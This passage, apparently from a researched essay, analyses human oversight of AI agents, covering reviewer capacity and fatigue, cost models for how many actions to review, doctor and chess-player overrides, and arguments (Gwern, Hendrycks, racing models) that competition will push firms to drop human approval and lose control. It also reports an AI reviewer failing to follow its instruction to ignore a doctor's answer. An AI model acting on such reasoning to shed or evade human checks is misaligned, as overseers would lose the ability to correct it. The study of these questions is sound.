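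Now the programmer opens seven more sessions but still handles 12 results an hour, so each of the ten agents gets attention only once every 50 minutes. It works for 10 of those minutes and waits for the other 40, or 80% of the time. Output hasn't changed. The extra waiting comes from having more agents open than one person can direct, and idle agents cost so little that there is no strong reason to close them.

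A session can also stay open while the person is in a meeting or asleep, or when there is nothing more to do. If those hours count as waiting, they inflate the figure further. An agent waiting for its next task also differs from one waiting for permission, because without the programmer it would have no work to do.

Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, points out that the study doesn't cover whether keeping the agents busy matters to the business. It matters if there is a long list of useful tasks that agents could do well without further instructions. In an earlier Anthropic survey, employees said 27% of their work with Claude consisted of tasks nobody would otherwise have done. Some of those were surely worth doing, but a company that always keeps its agents busy will eventually run out of useful tasks to give them.

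In the example, output rises only if the programmer spends less time on each result. Cutting the 5 minutes to 4 would raise it from 12 results an hour to 15. A faster agent wouldn't raise output, because the programmer would still have to read each result. Human attention does limit output here, as Wilmers and colleagues argue, but the 80% doesn't measure how much output is lost as a result.

### A night with nobody to wait for

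Agents also wait when no person is involved. In *My AI coding agents spend most of their time waiting*, Blahunka (2026) timed a night in which Claude agents built 11 features for a note-taking app in 14.6 hours. A Claude session acting as manager approved a plan for each feature, started an agent to build it and merged the finished code. Two other AI models reviewed every change.

| Activity | Minutes | Share of the night |
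|---|---|---|
| Tests of the app's screens | 292 | 33% |
| Checks and recordings on a simulated phone | 287 | 33% |
| The model thinking and writing | 227 | 26% |
| Waiting for the AI reviewers | 47 | 5% |
| Other tests, builds and the manager | 30 | 3% |

The model worked for only about a quarter of the night, even though it never had to wait for Blahunka. Most of the time went to proving that the code worked. Blahunka reports that the next run produced twice as many features after a few changes, mainly building two at once. After the person is removed from a job like this, the next slowest part limits its speed, so the gain will usually be smaller than the person's share of the waiting time suggests.

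The AI reviewers found 127 problems, of which Blahunka counted about 36 as real bugs, so each real bug took little more than a minute of waiting to find. The fixes took much longer, 289 minutes in total, because the agent had to test the feature again after each one. Another 56 of the problems were minor style issues, and each went through its own round of fixing and testing. Blahunka now saves those for a final clean-up. These figures come from one developer's night, and an AI agent sorted the minutes into categories with an expected error of about 10%, but saving trivial findings for the end would probably help with human reviewers too.

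### More work than anyone can read

Anthropic's engineers could not read everything their agents write even if they did nothing else. Hochstein quotes the study's estimates that, at 250 words a minute, a week's output would take 12 hours to read in marketing, 43 in finance, and 424 in engineering and research. The last figure is more than twice the 168 hours in a week.

People don't need to read all of the text, since much of it records steps that no longer matter. But somebody has to decide which tenth to read. One engineer told the researchers that agents are bad at signalling which parts need attention, and compared them to children who ask for help with a juice box as urgently as with a bleeding finger.

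Employees have responded by building tools to watch their agents, and agents to sort other agents' requests. The share of interactive sessions spent on this *meta-work* rose from 10% to 22%, and reached 29% among infrastructure engineers. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says AI Agents Cut Its Entry-Level Hiring; Experts Question the Report* (2026), citing the Guardian, reports the figure as 22% of employees' time. The share of sessions is not the share of time, because employees also spend time in meetings and on work without Claude.

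In return, the company was getting about five times as many commits (saved changes to the code) from its engineers by August as in December 2025. A Korean summary, *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), describes a comparison between 192 engineers who had adopted agents and 74 who had not. Adopters wrote much more code, and colleagues deleted or reversed the agents' code no more often than code that people had written.

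This is mildly reassuring about quality. But engineers did not adopt agents at random, as the study acknowledges, and somebody has to notice a fault before reversing the change. If people read a smaller share of the code, the reversal rate could stay low while hidden faults increased. According to Bot Mutiny, outside researchers also questioned the motives behind the study because Anthropic was preparing for a possible stock market listing.

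### Where people improve the result

Keeping a person in the loop sometimes improves the quality of an agent's work rather than reducing it, according to experiments cited in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*. Three of the systems tested, Cocoa, CowPilot and Magentic-UI, let people edit an agent's plan or take over its work. In another experiment, collaboration improved performance with both real and simulated users, although poor communication added steps when the users were simulated.

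People contributed something the agents lacked, because they knew their own preferences, could rescue a stuck agent, and changed their minds about what they wanted as the work went on. None of this requires people to inspect every step, and they are poor at inspecting.

The researchers ran three studies with 12 people in each. In the first, people used an agent that works through a web browser, and could watch a written record of everything it did. The agent and its user got a price comparison of an aquarium's annual passes wrong in 10 of 12 attempts, but failed at ordering a pizza in only one of nine. The participant who failed had read in the record that the agent had added three items to the basket, and didn't realize there were only two.

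For the last study, the researchers designed a better display, which listed what the task required and what the agent had assumed. People found errors faster with it, but their final judgements were hardly more accurate. When they missed an error, they were also more confident that the agent was right. Good design can evidently make reviews faster without helping people catch many more errors.

In an intermediate study that compared three designs, people found the fewest errors when shown a flowchart of the agent's process. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's approach was reasonable. People who rely heavily on approving plans could make the same mistake.

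### Losing the skill to review

Reviewing code well takes skills that people mostly acquire by writing it. Mitchell and colleagues trace this problem to a 1983 paper by Bainbridge, who called it an irony of automation. As a system takes over more of the work, its operators lose practice and lose track of what it is doing. This leaves them least prepared when the system fails and they have to step in.

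Mitchell and colleagues cite early signs of this among programmers. Experienced developers who supervise coding agents take shortcuts, such as trusting that the agent will do what its plan says, or assuming that code is correct because it passes its tests. They become less familiar with the code and then struggle to find and fix even simple faults. Because developers often train AI systems on human feedback, careless approvals could also train later models to produce poor work.

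The remedies take time away from production. Mitchell and colleagues want tools to interrupt people at important moments, and employers to rotate reviewers and give them practice at the underlying work. The figures on pull requests and waiting time don't include this loss, because it comes years later.

Changes in hiring could make it larger. Junior staff made up 27% of Anthropic's new technical employees in early 2025 and 9% in 2026. The company now looks for judgement more than the ability to carry out well-defined tasks. Hochstein objects that senior engineers start out as junior ones, so an industry that stops hiring beginners will eventually run out of people who can tell when an agent is wrong. One company's hiring isn't enough to show whether that will happen. Agents may improve enough to need less checking, or beginners may learn in some other way.

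### How much to review

Nobody can review everything, so people have to decide what to leave unreviewed. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) treats the placement of approvals as an economic question. A simple model shows how such a calculation works.

Let $c$ be the cost of reviewing one action, and $h$ the harm to expect from leaving one action unreviewed while people review all the others. Errors also spread, because later work builds on earlier mistakes that nobody caught. If people leave a share $u$ of the actions unreviewed, the harm from each of those rises to $h(1+\beta u)$, where $\beta$ describes how fast errors spread. The total cost per action is then

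$$c(1-u) + hu(1+\beta u).$$

Leaving slightly more unreviewed saves $c$ and adds harm of $h(1+2\beta u)$. The total is lowest where these are equal, which gives

$$u = \frac{c-h}{2\beta h}.$$

If the harm from one action is 0.3 times the cost of reviewing it and $\beta$ is 1.5, the best share of actions to leave unreviewed is 0.7 ÷ 0.9, or 0.78, so people should review about two actions in nine. If errors spread twice as fast, the unreviewed share falls to 0.39. If the harm from one action is at least as large as the cost of reviewing it, people should review everything.

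If one review costs 1, reviewing everything costs 1.00 per action, the best mixture of reviewing and not reviewing costs 0.73, and reviewing nothing costs 0.75. A company with these numbers would save a lot by giving up universal review, but would then lose almost nothing by dropping the remaining reviews as well. A small mistake in estimating the harm could easily reverse the choice between the best mixture and no review.

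The formula also assumes that a reviewer catches every error. In this example, a single review can prevent harm of at most 1.2 times its cost, so a reviewer who catches less than 83% of errors isn't worth the time. The people in Anthropic's experiment caught 13.6%. Leaving aside how errors spread, a review that catches so few is worthwhile only when the expected harm is more than seven times its cost.

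*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) adds fatigue to the calculation. In one simulation, the reviewer judges the first 25 actions perfectly, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further action, down to a minimum of 20%. The test set contained 125 actions, chosen to be hard to judge. Sending all of them to this reviewer let 57% of the dangerous ones through, while sending only the riskiest 64% let 42% through. For a reviewer who could manage 50 actions before tiring, the best share to send was 72%.

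These percentages don't predict results in ordinary work, where a far smaller share of actions is risky. Turan also assumed the pattern of fatigue rather than measuring it in people. Anthropic's testers did get worse with practice, but their reliability started at about 17% instead of 100%. It had much less room to fall, so reducing their workload would have helped far less than it helps the reviewer in the simulation.

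The models work best when applied separately to different kinds of action. Editing a file that the programmer can restore in seconds has a very small $h$, while deleting a customer database has an enormous one. Even an inattentive reviewer may be worth having for actions like the deletion, if such requests are rare enough to stand out.

Among the forms of human review that have been well studied, approving every command is therefore the worst use of a person's time. It interrupts constantly, and people miss most of what it is supposed to catch. An automated check on single actions adds little overhead and catches much more, so people can spend their attention on plans, changes to live systems and messages to others. These require few decisions, and the person often knows something that the agent doesn't. It is less clear whether reviewing finished code is a good use of time, since it can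 take hours and people often miss errors in an agent's results. The evidence for reviewing plans is also weaker than the 39% rejection rate suggests, because that rate includes changes of mind as well as real faults. Planting serious faults in plans, as Anthropic planted dangerous commands, would show how many of those faults people catch.

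## Chess and medical diagnosis

People who review a coding agent's commands mostly fail by approving something dangerous. A chess player or doctor who makes the final decision can also replace a machine's good decision with a worse one, in which case performance drops because of the person's judgement rather than delay.

Surgical teams lose little performance when a surgeon steers the robot, partly because surgeons still operate better than robots do on their own. Chess programs have been stronger than any human for about twenty years, and language models now often outscore doctors on written cases.

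### When overruling the machine helps

Suppose a machine gets 90 of 100 diagnoses right, and a doctor overrules it in 10 cases. If the machine was right in 6 of those cases, the doctor in 3, and neither in 1, the number of correct diagnoses falls to 90 − 6 + 3 = 87. If the doctor had been right in 6 and the machine in 3, it would have risen to 93.

In general, if the machine's accuracy is $A$ and the person overrules it in a share $q$ of cases, the final accuracy is

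$$A + q(h - m),$$

where $h$ and $m$ are the person's and the machine's accuracy on the overruled cases. Overruling helps only if $h$ is larger than $m$. A doctor who would get only 75 cases right alone can therefore improve on the machine by choosing well when to overrule it, while one who would get 89 right can make the result worse.

The formula counts all errors equally. If one of the doctor's 3 good overrides prevented a death and the 6 bad ones only led to unnecessary blood tests, the lower score would be well worth accepting.

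### Chess with an engine at hand

In June 1998, a year after losing to IBM's computer Deep Blue, the world champion Garry Kasparov played Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, in a match where both players could consult a chess engine and a database of past games before choosing a move. The match ended 3–3. A month earlier, Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 in fast games without computers.

Kasparov's explanation was that the engines had cancelled out his advantage in calculation. This is plausible, but the evidence is only ten games. No engine played alone, so the match also can't show whether either player improved on the engine's play.

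Online freestyle chess tournaments allowed any combination of people and computers. In 2005, two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won one using three computers, beating grandmasters who also had chess engines. According to *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026), Kasparov concluded that directing several engines well can make up for weaker chess skill. This is his interpretation of a single tournament, and nobody entered the same three computers without the amateurs, so the result doesn't show how much the amateurs contributed.

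Other results from those years also favoured people using chess engines. According to *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh, 2024), these teams, known as centaurs, outperformed the best people and the best machines in freestyle tournaments between 2005 and 2008. In 2005, the German correspondence grandmaster Arno Nickel, consulting engines, won two games and drew a third against Hydra, then the most powerful chess computer. These claims are based on game results. Centaur players also said they knew where they were better than their program, which was stronger overall, but this was their own impression.

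The later evidence is harder to interpret. The writer Kevin Kelly reported that in a 2014 freestyle event, centaurs won 53 games and engines playing alone won 42. Without the number of games each group played, these totals don't give a success rate.

Engines have since become much stronger. The best now have ratings of about 3,600, while the highest rating any human has reached is 2,882. The two scales aren't strictly comparable, but with a gap of 700 points, the human would be expected to score less than 2%. A player who overrules such an engine on instinct will nearly always choose a worse move.

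According to Kasparov, as reported in *Scaling Artificial Intelligence for Digital Wargaming in Support of Decision-Making* (2024), the person's job changed as this happened. People at first handled strategy and left tactics to the computer, then increasingly checked that its moves suited their plans. This is his recollection, and it doesn't measure how much the checking helped.

Correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and may use engines, offers many more games. In recent world championship finals, roughly nine in ten or more have been draws. This is consistent with some people's conclusion that the human no longer adds anything, but so many draws would also make a real contribution hard to detect. If 95% of games are drawn, a player who wins all the rest still scores only 52.5%. A better test would include engines playing without humans, with the same computers and time,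 and start games from unbalanced positions, where draws are less likely.

Shoresh ran a related simulation that combined a program trained to copy human moves with a much stronger engine. In principle, choosing well between their moves could produce better play than either program alone. A neural network learned to make that choice better than a chess expert did. So a person may not be the best judge of when to use humanlike moves, even if those moves are still useful to an engine.

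### Experiments with people and AI

The 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues covers 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, on many tasks beyond chess. On average, people working with AI scored 0.23 standard deviations below the better of the person or the AI working alone, which puts the average team at about the 41st percentile of the better one's scores. Teams tended to score lower than the better one alone when the AI was the stronger of the two, and higher when the person was.

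The type of task mattered too. Teams lost 0.27 standard deviations when they had to choose from fixed options. When they had to create something, such as text or an image, they gained 0.19, though that gain could be due to chance.

The comparison is slightly unfair to the teams, because the researchers picked the better of the person and the AI after seeing both results. If the two are equally good, one will usually score higher by luck, and the team is then compared with that higher score. This can't explain large losses, but it may explain part of a small one.

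Most of these experiments used older AI that sorted or scored things, so they are now mainly of historical interest. The 2026 update by Vaccaro and colleagues covers only generative AI and shares almost no studies with the first analysis. It found a similar shortfall, which suggests that the problem persists with newer systems.

The update also suggests dividing the work as a remedy, since teams did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task. Only three of the earlier experiments had divided the work this way in advance. The finding is a correlation across very different studies, but it makes sense, because a person doing a separate part of the job has fewer chances to overrule the AI where it is stronger.

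Explanations from the AI made no significant difference in the 2024 analysis, but in the update they were associated with larger gains over unaided people. They may help people spot the AI's mistakes, or they may simply make people more willing to accept its answers. Either would raise scores when the AI is usually right, but only spotting mistakes would make people better at overseeing it.

### Fifty doctors and GPT-4

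In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 American physicians an hour to work through up to six cases based on real patients. All could use their usual reference works, and half could also use GPT-4. Each case described the patient's history, examination and test results. The physicians named three possible diagnoses, listed the findings for and against each, chose the most likely one and proposed next steps.

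Graders marked each answer out of 19 without knowing which group it came from. The doctors' median score was 74% without GPT-4 and 76% with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, 16 points higher than the doctors who used it.

The scoring grid favored thorough written answers. Only 2 of the 19 points depended on the final diagnosis, while 12 were for findings for and against the candidate diagnoses. A language model can easily list many such findings, so GPT-4's lead probably overstates how much better it was at naming the disease. GPT-4 was also given a prompt that the researchers had refined, whereas the doctors had to write their own.

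It is unclear why the doctors gained so little. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the trial tested none of the proposed explanations, such as poor prompts or doctors dismissing suggestions that contradicted their first impression. The result doesn't rule out a modest benefit, since the plausible range runs up to 8 points.

A companion trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, tested 92 physicians on what to do next for the patients in five cases. This time the doctors with GPT-4 scored higher than those without it and about as well as GPT-4 alone, so keeping the doctor in charge barely reduced performance.

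### Getting more from the same AI

The next trial kept the original six cases and scoring but changed how the doctors worked with the AI. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues set up a version of GPT-4 that analysed each case separately from the doctor, then listed where the two analyses agreed and disagreed and criticised both. Some of the 70 doctors saw the AI's analysis first, and others wrote their own first.

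Doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85%. Those who saw it second scored 82%, up from 75% before they saw it. The AI alone averaged 87%, which was not significantly higher than either group's score. Since GPT-4 alone did about as well as it had in the first trial, a better model can't explain the improvement. Some of the second group's gain may have come from looking at the case again.

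The AI's second opinion was also less independent than it looked. When the AI received the doctor's answer along with the case, its own analysis included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% in matched cases where it went first. This happened even though its instructions were to ignore the doctor's answer at that stage. A second opinion influenced by the first will miss some of the errors it is supposed to catch.

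Scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after doctors saw the second opinion, and fell in 12.

### Counting good and bad overrides

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, recorded doctors' answers before and after they saw the AI's advice, which allows a direct test of the override condition. Forty-six physicians each answered 16 multiple-choice questions about skin disease. They then saw the answer from an AI system called CORA, with passages from medical guidelines and a textbook, and could change their own answer.

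The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The published counts imply that CORA's answers were right 87.5% of the time, so accepting all of them would have added another 5 points.

In 219 of the 736 decisions, either CORA or the doctor was right at first, but not both. CORA was right in 171 of them and the doctor in 48.

| Who was right at first | Doctor accepted CORA's answer | Doctor rejected it |
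|---|---|---|
| CORA | 110 | 61 |
| Doctor | 17 | 31 |

The doctor was right in 31 (34%) of the 92 rejections in the right-hand column. Overruling CORA would have helped only if the doctor had been right in more than half of them.

Doctors also judged whether each cited passage supported CORA's answer. When CORA was wrong but a passage seemed to support it, they abandoned their own correct answer in 15 of 23 cases. When no passage seemed to support CORA's wrong answer, they kept their own correct one in 23 of 25 cases. But they also rejected 33 of 50 of CORA's correct answers that seemed unsupported. When the evidence looked weak, overruling CORA was therefore wrong in 33 cases and right in 23.

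These groups are small, and doctors might be more or less willing to reject an answer with a real patient. Still, the trial shows that people can notice most of the suspicious-looking errors but lower accuracy by rejecting too many correct answers.

The table shows results from the companion trial and the three trials that also tested the AI on its own. Scoring differs between rows, so figures can be compared only within a row.

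| Trial | Doctor | Doctor with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* | 34% | 41% | 42% |
| Everett and colleagues | 75% | 82–85% | 87% |
| Chanda and colleagues | 70.8% | 82.6% | 87.5% |

The wider evidence is limited. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, a 2026 review by Wang, Zhang and colleagues, found ten suitable published studies, but its average gain of 4.88 points in combined scores for diagnosis and treatment came from only two of them. The predicted result for a new study ranged from a loss of 32 points to a gain of 41.

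### What written cases leave out

A written case gives the AI information that a doctor has already gathered. For example, the doctor may have asked about a recent trip, noticed a rash and included both in the summary. An AI that reads the summary may diagnose the disease easily, but this doesn't show that it would have asked about the trip. The doctors in these trials couldn't question or examine the patients either, so they had no chance to use skills that the AI lacked.

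In *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024), Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues gave OpenAI's o1 model and two experienced doctors the real hospital records of 79 emergency patients. With only the information available on arrival, the model found the exact diagnosis or one very close to it in 65.8% of cases, compared with 54.4% and 48.1% for the doctors. By admission to a ward or intensive care, the model's lead over the better doctor had shrunk from 11 percentage points to 4. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) reports the published version's figures as 67% for the model and 55% for physicians.

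Even this test used only text, as Smithsonian Magazine notes. The doctors worked from notes written by other staff and had never met the patients. Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge that an accurate diagnosis is only part of an emergency doctor's work. Emergency doctors also have to decide who needs treatment first and who can go home.

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* came closer to ordinary practice, because the doctors worked through simulated consultations. They included the right diagnosis among their top three in 65% of consultations without AI and 75% with it. This is good evidence that AI can help a doctor in a consultation, but it doesn't show that AI could have run the consultation alone.

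### As the machine improves

A more accurate system leaves doctors fewer errors to correct. With GPT-5 in place of the model used in the trial, CORA scored 93% on a larger set of similar questions. In the trial, doctors kept a wrong answer in about 9.5% of the cases where CORA was correct. If they did the same with the GPT-5 version, they would reject about 9 correct answers in every 100 cases and have only 7 errors to correct. Even if they corrected all 7, they would score lower than CORA alone.

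Doctors would probably come to trust a better system more, so the loss might not be large. But more trust also makes it easier to miss the remaining errors, and approval fatigue gets worse when nearly every answer a person checks is right. Models can also improve very quickly. On the five cases about what to do next, GPT-4 scored 42% and o1-preview, released in September 2024, scored 86%. Brodeur and colleagues did not test doctors using the newer model, so we don't know how much of that gain doctors would have kept.

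A person can still contribute knowledge that a stronger machine lacks. In *First, do NOHARM* (since updated), Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) had 101 physicians write plans for patients in cases based on real requests for specialist advice. Using GPT-5.4 improved the physicians' plans, but they still scored below those of leading models working alone, partly because the physicians left out good suggestions. If they had added all of GPT-5.4's suggestions, useful or not, to their own plans, the result would have beaten both the plans they wrote with its help and those of the models alone. The physicians therefore knew things the model had missed, but lost much of the benefit in how they combined its answers with their own.

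Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, used a calculation to combine physicians' diagnoses with those of five language models on 2,133 written cases. The mixed groups were more accurate than single doctors, groups of doctors, single models and groups of models, because people and models made different mistakes. The physicians improved the result without making the final decision, so this supports keeping human judgement but not necessarily a human veto.

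Other models may take over some of this role. Wu and colleagues also had models review one another's plans, which reduced potential harm when a strong model made the final review. Combining models from different companies worked better than having one model check itself. A doctor's review remains useful only as long as the doctor catches something a second model would miss.

Doctors have a more durable advantage in what they can learn from the patient. They can feel a swollen abdomen, notice that a patient is hiding a drinking problem, or find out that someone would rather live with pain than risk an operation. If the AI doesn't have this information, a doctor who overrules it may well be right. The doctor could also give the AI the missing facts and ask again, to see whether the disagreement came from those facts or from the reasoning.

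The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* argues that rules should require overseers to show that they can override a system, because their skills fade as the machine does more of the work. A hospital could test its doctors by recording their answers and the AI's separately for a few months, then checking which was right whenever they disagreed. If the doctors were right about abdominal pain but wrong about rashes, the hospital could give them the final say on abdominal pain and ask for a second opinion before they overruled the AI on a rash.

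## Does competition remove the human?

A hospital can choose to let its doctors overrule an AI only in cases where they improve the result. A business may not have that choice if its rivals grow faster by leaving people out entirely. Several writers on AI expect competition to remove people from most decisions, whatever individual firms prefer.

### Why better machines make people look slower

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern argues against a proposal to make AI safe by limiting it to giving advice. People would check the advice and carry it out themselves, as drivers do with directions from Google Maps. Gwern expects such "tool AIs" to lose out to "agent AIs", which act on their own.

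One reason is Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. If people account for a share $h$ of the time a process takes, speeding up everything else can make the process at most $1/h$ times as fast. In Gwern's example, a person causes half the delay in a high-frequency trading system, which buys and sells within fractions of a second, so better software can at most double the system's speed. In the hypothetical job with fifteen waits, an infinitely fast agent would save only a quarter of the 40 minutes, while removing the person would save three quarters. Gwern thinks a firm may then accept a replacement that is worse than the person in many other ways.

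Gwern also expects agents to be more intelligent than tools, because they can choose what to study, run experiments and decide how long to work on a problem. An agent can always limit itself to giving advice, so in principle it should never do worse than a tool. Gwern acknowledges that this holds only if the agent has learned when not to act, and people often want to approve an agent's actions because they doubt that it has. Gwern concedes that laws and fear of rare disasters "may slow or stop" the spread of agents, but expects the pressure to remain.

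*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) describes the same pressure as a form of evolution. AI systems meet the three conditions for natural selection: they differ from one another, developers reuse the features of successful ones, and some spread faster than others. In Hendrycks's illustrative story, people check an AI's work carefully at first. After months or years in which it needs no correction, firms drop the checks to save money, and those that refuse fall behind.

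Hendrycks also imagines a war in which a government must decide whether to give its weapons more autonomy. The enemy has already done so, and the government expects certain defeat unless it does the same, which it thinks carries a 10% chance of losing control of the weapons. If autonomy guaranteed victory, the government would refuse only if it thought losing control was more than ten times as bad as losing the war. If it would still lose the war half the time with autonomy, refusing makes sense once losing control is more than five and a half times as bad. The enemy is running the same 10% risk, so if the two risks are independent, there is a 19% chance that at least one side loses control.

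*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) looks beyond single firms and armies to whole economies and governments. It argues that these serve people partly because they depend on people's work. About 60% of American GDP goes to workers. If AI did most of that work, a state could live on taxes from AI profits and would have less reason to care what its citizens want. People might stay rich and still lose their influence over what the economy produces.

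Kulveit and colleagues expect firms that keep strict human oversight to suffer a significant disadvantage, possibly until they can no longer compete, but give no figure for it. The prediction depends on the three conditions set out at the beginning: the loss must be large, it must affect something rivals compete on, and no lighter form of control can recover it. Kulveit and colleagues argue mainly for the first two.

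*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios including this one, points out that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. If progress stalled while people still caught errors that machines missed, firms would have a reason to keep those people. A stall is hard to count on given the recent pace of AI, but a machine can also become much faster without becoming trustworthy enough to run unsupervised.

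### A race that rewards carelessness

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modeled the worry mathematically in *Racing to the Precipice*. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability $c$, drawn at random between 0 and $\mu$, and chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest $c - s$ wins, so precautions always slow a team down. The winner's AI succeeds with probability $s$ and otherwise causes a disaster.

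A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at $1 - e$, where $e$ is enmity. A team with $e = 0$ doesn't mind who wins, while one with $e = 1$ thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest version, no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. Suppose one of $n$ teams lowers its safety by a tiny amount $\varepsilon$. Its chance of winning rises by $\varepsilon/\mu$, and winning instead of a rival is worth $se$ to it, so it gains $\varepsilon se/\mu$. But it would have won one race in $n$ anyway, and those wins are now riskier, which costs it $\varepsilon/n$. Teams stop cutting safety when the two are equal:

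$$s = \frac{\mu}{en},$$

or at $s = 1$ if the formula gives more than 1.

With $\mu = 1$ and enmity $e = 1$, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, so the risk of disaster is 50%. With five teams, the risk is 80%. Halving the enmity eliminates the risk with two teams and lowers it to 60% with five.

In the model, more rivals therefore usually mean more danger, but the danger can fall when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than cutting corners. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. With $e = 0.5$ and $\mu = 6$, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from about 2.1% to 0.5%. With $\mu = 1$, the same change raises it from 56% to 72%.

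Armstrong and colleagues list several simplifications in their model, such as giving all teams the same enmity and skipping the steps by which they would reach a stable choice. For firms that use agents, the larger omission is that no regulator, court, insurer or customer punishes a careless team. The model also ends the race once one team wins, whereas the second-largest robotaxi company can still sell rides. The enmity $e$ is probably well below 1 for most businesses but may be close to 1 in a war, which fits the drone makers' rush towards automatic guidance.

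### Two firms and the cost of accidents

In an invented example where carelessness is punished, two firms rent out similar agents, and each has a person approve risky actions. Each firm earns $50 million a year. If one stops requiring approval, it delivers sooner and takes customers worth $10 million a year from the other. Its agents also cause an extra $30 million of harm a year. The firm pays part of that through lawsuits, refunds and lost customers, and other people bear the rest.

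| What the firms do | Yearly profit if a firm pays 20% of the harm | Yearly profit if a firm pays 50% of the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep approval | $50 million each | $50 million each |
| One drops it | $54 million for that firm, $40 million for its rival | $45 million for that firm, $40 million for its rival |
| Both drop it | $44 million each | $35 million each |

When firms pay for 20% of the harm, each earns more by dropping approval, whatever the other does. So both drop it, neither gains customers, and each ends up $6 million poorer than before. Other people bear $48 million of harm a year. When firms pay for half the harm, each earns more by keeping approval, even if its rival has dropped it.

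In general, dropping control pays when

$$g > \lambda H,$$

where $g$ is the gain in profit from extra sales, $H$ is the extra harm and $\lambda$ is the share of it that the firm pays. Here the choice reverses when the firm pays more than a third. As agents get faster, waiting for a person becomes a larger part of each job and $g$ probably rises, so courts would have to make firms pay a larger share to keep the same control in place.

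Liability works less well against rare disasters. Suppose the $30 million is the average cost of a 1% yearly chance of a $3 billion accident. A firm worth $500 million can't lose more than that, so its expected loss is only $5 million a year. It would drop approval to gain $10 million, even under a law that made it liable for all the damage. Compulsory insurance could change that if an insurer could cover the whole loss and set the premium to match the risk.

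Liability also gives firms a reason to keep human control only if it works. Anthropic's testers refused 13.6% of dangerous commands. If the people approving actions caught the same share of the harm, approval would prevent about $4 million of the $30 million. A firm that paid for all the harm would still save money by dropping approval.

### When trading became too fast for people

Much of what Gwern and Hendrycks predict has already happened in financial markets. The same basket of large American companies trades both as a futures contract and as shares in a fund. If the futures price rises first, a trader can make an almost certain profit by selling the futures and buying the fund before its price catches up, and whoever acts first takes that profit.

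*The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) measured how long such opportunities lasted. According to a summary by the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, the median duration fell from 97 milliseconds in 2005 to 7 milliseconds in 2011, while the profit per opportunity stayed about the same. A person needs roughly 250 milliseconds just to react to a signal, so people were already too slow for the typical opportunity in 2005, and machines continued to compete with each other on speed after that.

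The race has since become far faster. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) found about one race a minute in each share of the FTSE 100, an index of large companies listed in London. Races most often lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second, and they made up about 20% of trading volume. Six firms accounted for over 80% of the wins and losses. The paper estimates that about $5 billion a year is at stake worldwide.

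A firm whose staff approved each of these trades would never win one, so Gwern's argument holds here as stated. But speed decides the outcome only because exchanges process orders one at a time as they arrive. Budish and colleagues propose collecting orders for, say, a tenth of a second and then matching the whole batch at a single price. A lead of a few microseconds would then seldom matter. A tenth of a second is still too short for a person to approve a trade, and an interval long enough for people would leave prices out of date for longer. Even so, whoever writes a market's rules can partly decide whether human slowness is a disadvantage. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that removing these races would also cut the market's cost of liquidity (roughly what other investors pay to trade immediately) by 17%.

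### Limits and halts instead of approval

On 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and then recovered most of the loss within minutes, in what is now called the flash crash. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* describes how a fund manager's automated program sold about 35,000 futures contracts in the 13 minutes up to 2:45 pm. At 2:45:28, a safeguard at the Chicago exchange stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. Selling pressure eased, buyers returned and the price began to recover. The fund's program kept selling until 2:51.

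CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, credits the pause with giving traders time to enter, change or cancel their orders. It has an interest in praising its own safeguard, but the regulators' timeline also puts the recovery just after the pause. The pause started automatically, on a trigger people had set in advance, and five seconds is hardly long enough to find out what is going wrong.

The controls that regulators added afterwards give people more time. CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) reports that in June the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American share trading, approved circuit breakers for individual shares. If a share's price moved by 10% within five minutes, every American exchange had to stop trading it for five minutes. The rule doesn't interrupt trading on an ordinary day. When a halt does occur, it applies to all rivals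 at once, so no firm gains by trading through it.

In November 2010 the SEC also required brokers to have controls that stop mistaken orders and orders beyond preset financial limits before they reach the market. Nearly two years later, the rule achieved little at one of the largest American brokers because the firm hadn't followed it.

Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in American listed shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) reports that a technician missed one of eight servers when the firm installed new software in late July 2012. On 1 August, old code on that server kept sending orders that other parts of Knight's system had already recorded as complete. It turned 212 customer orders into over 4 million trades in 45 minutes, and Knight lost more than $460 million.

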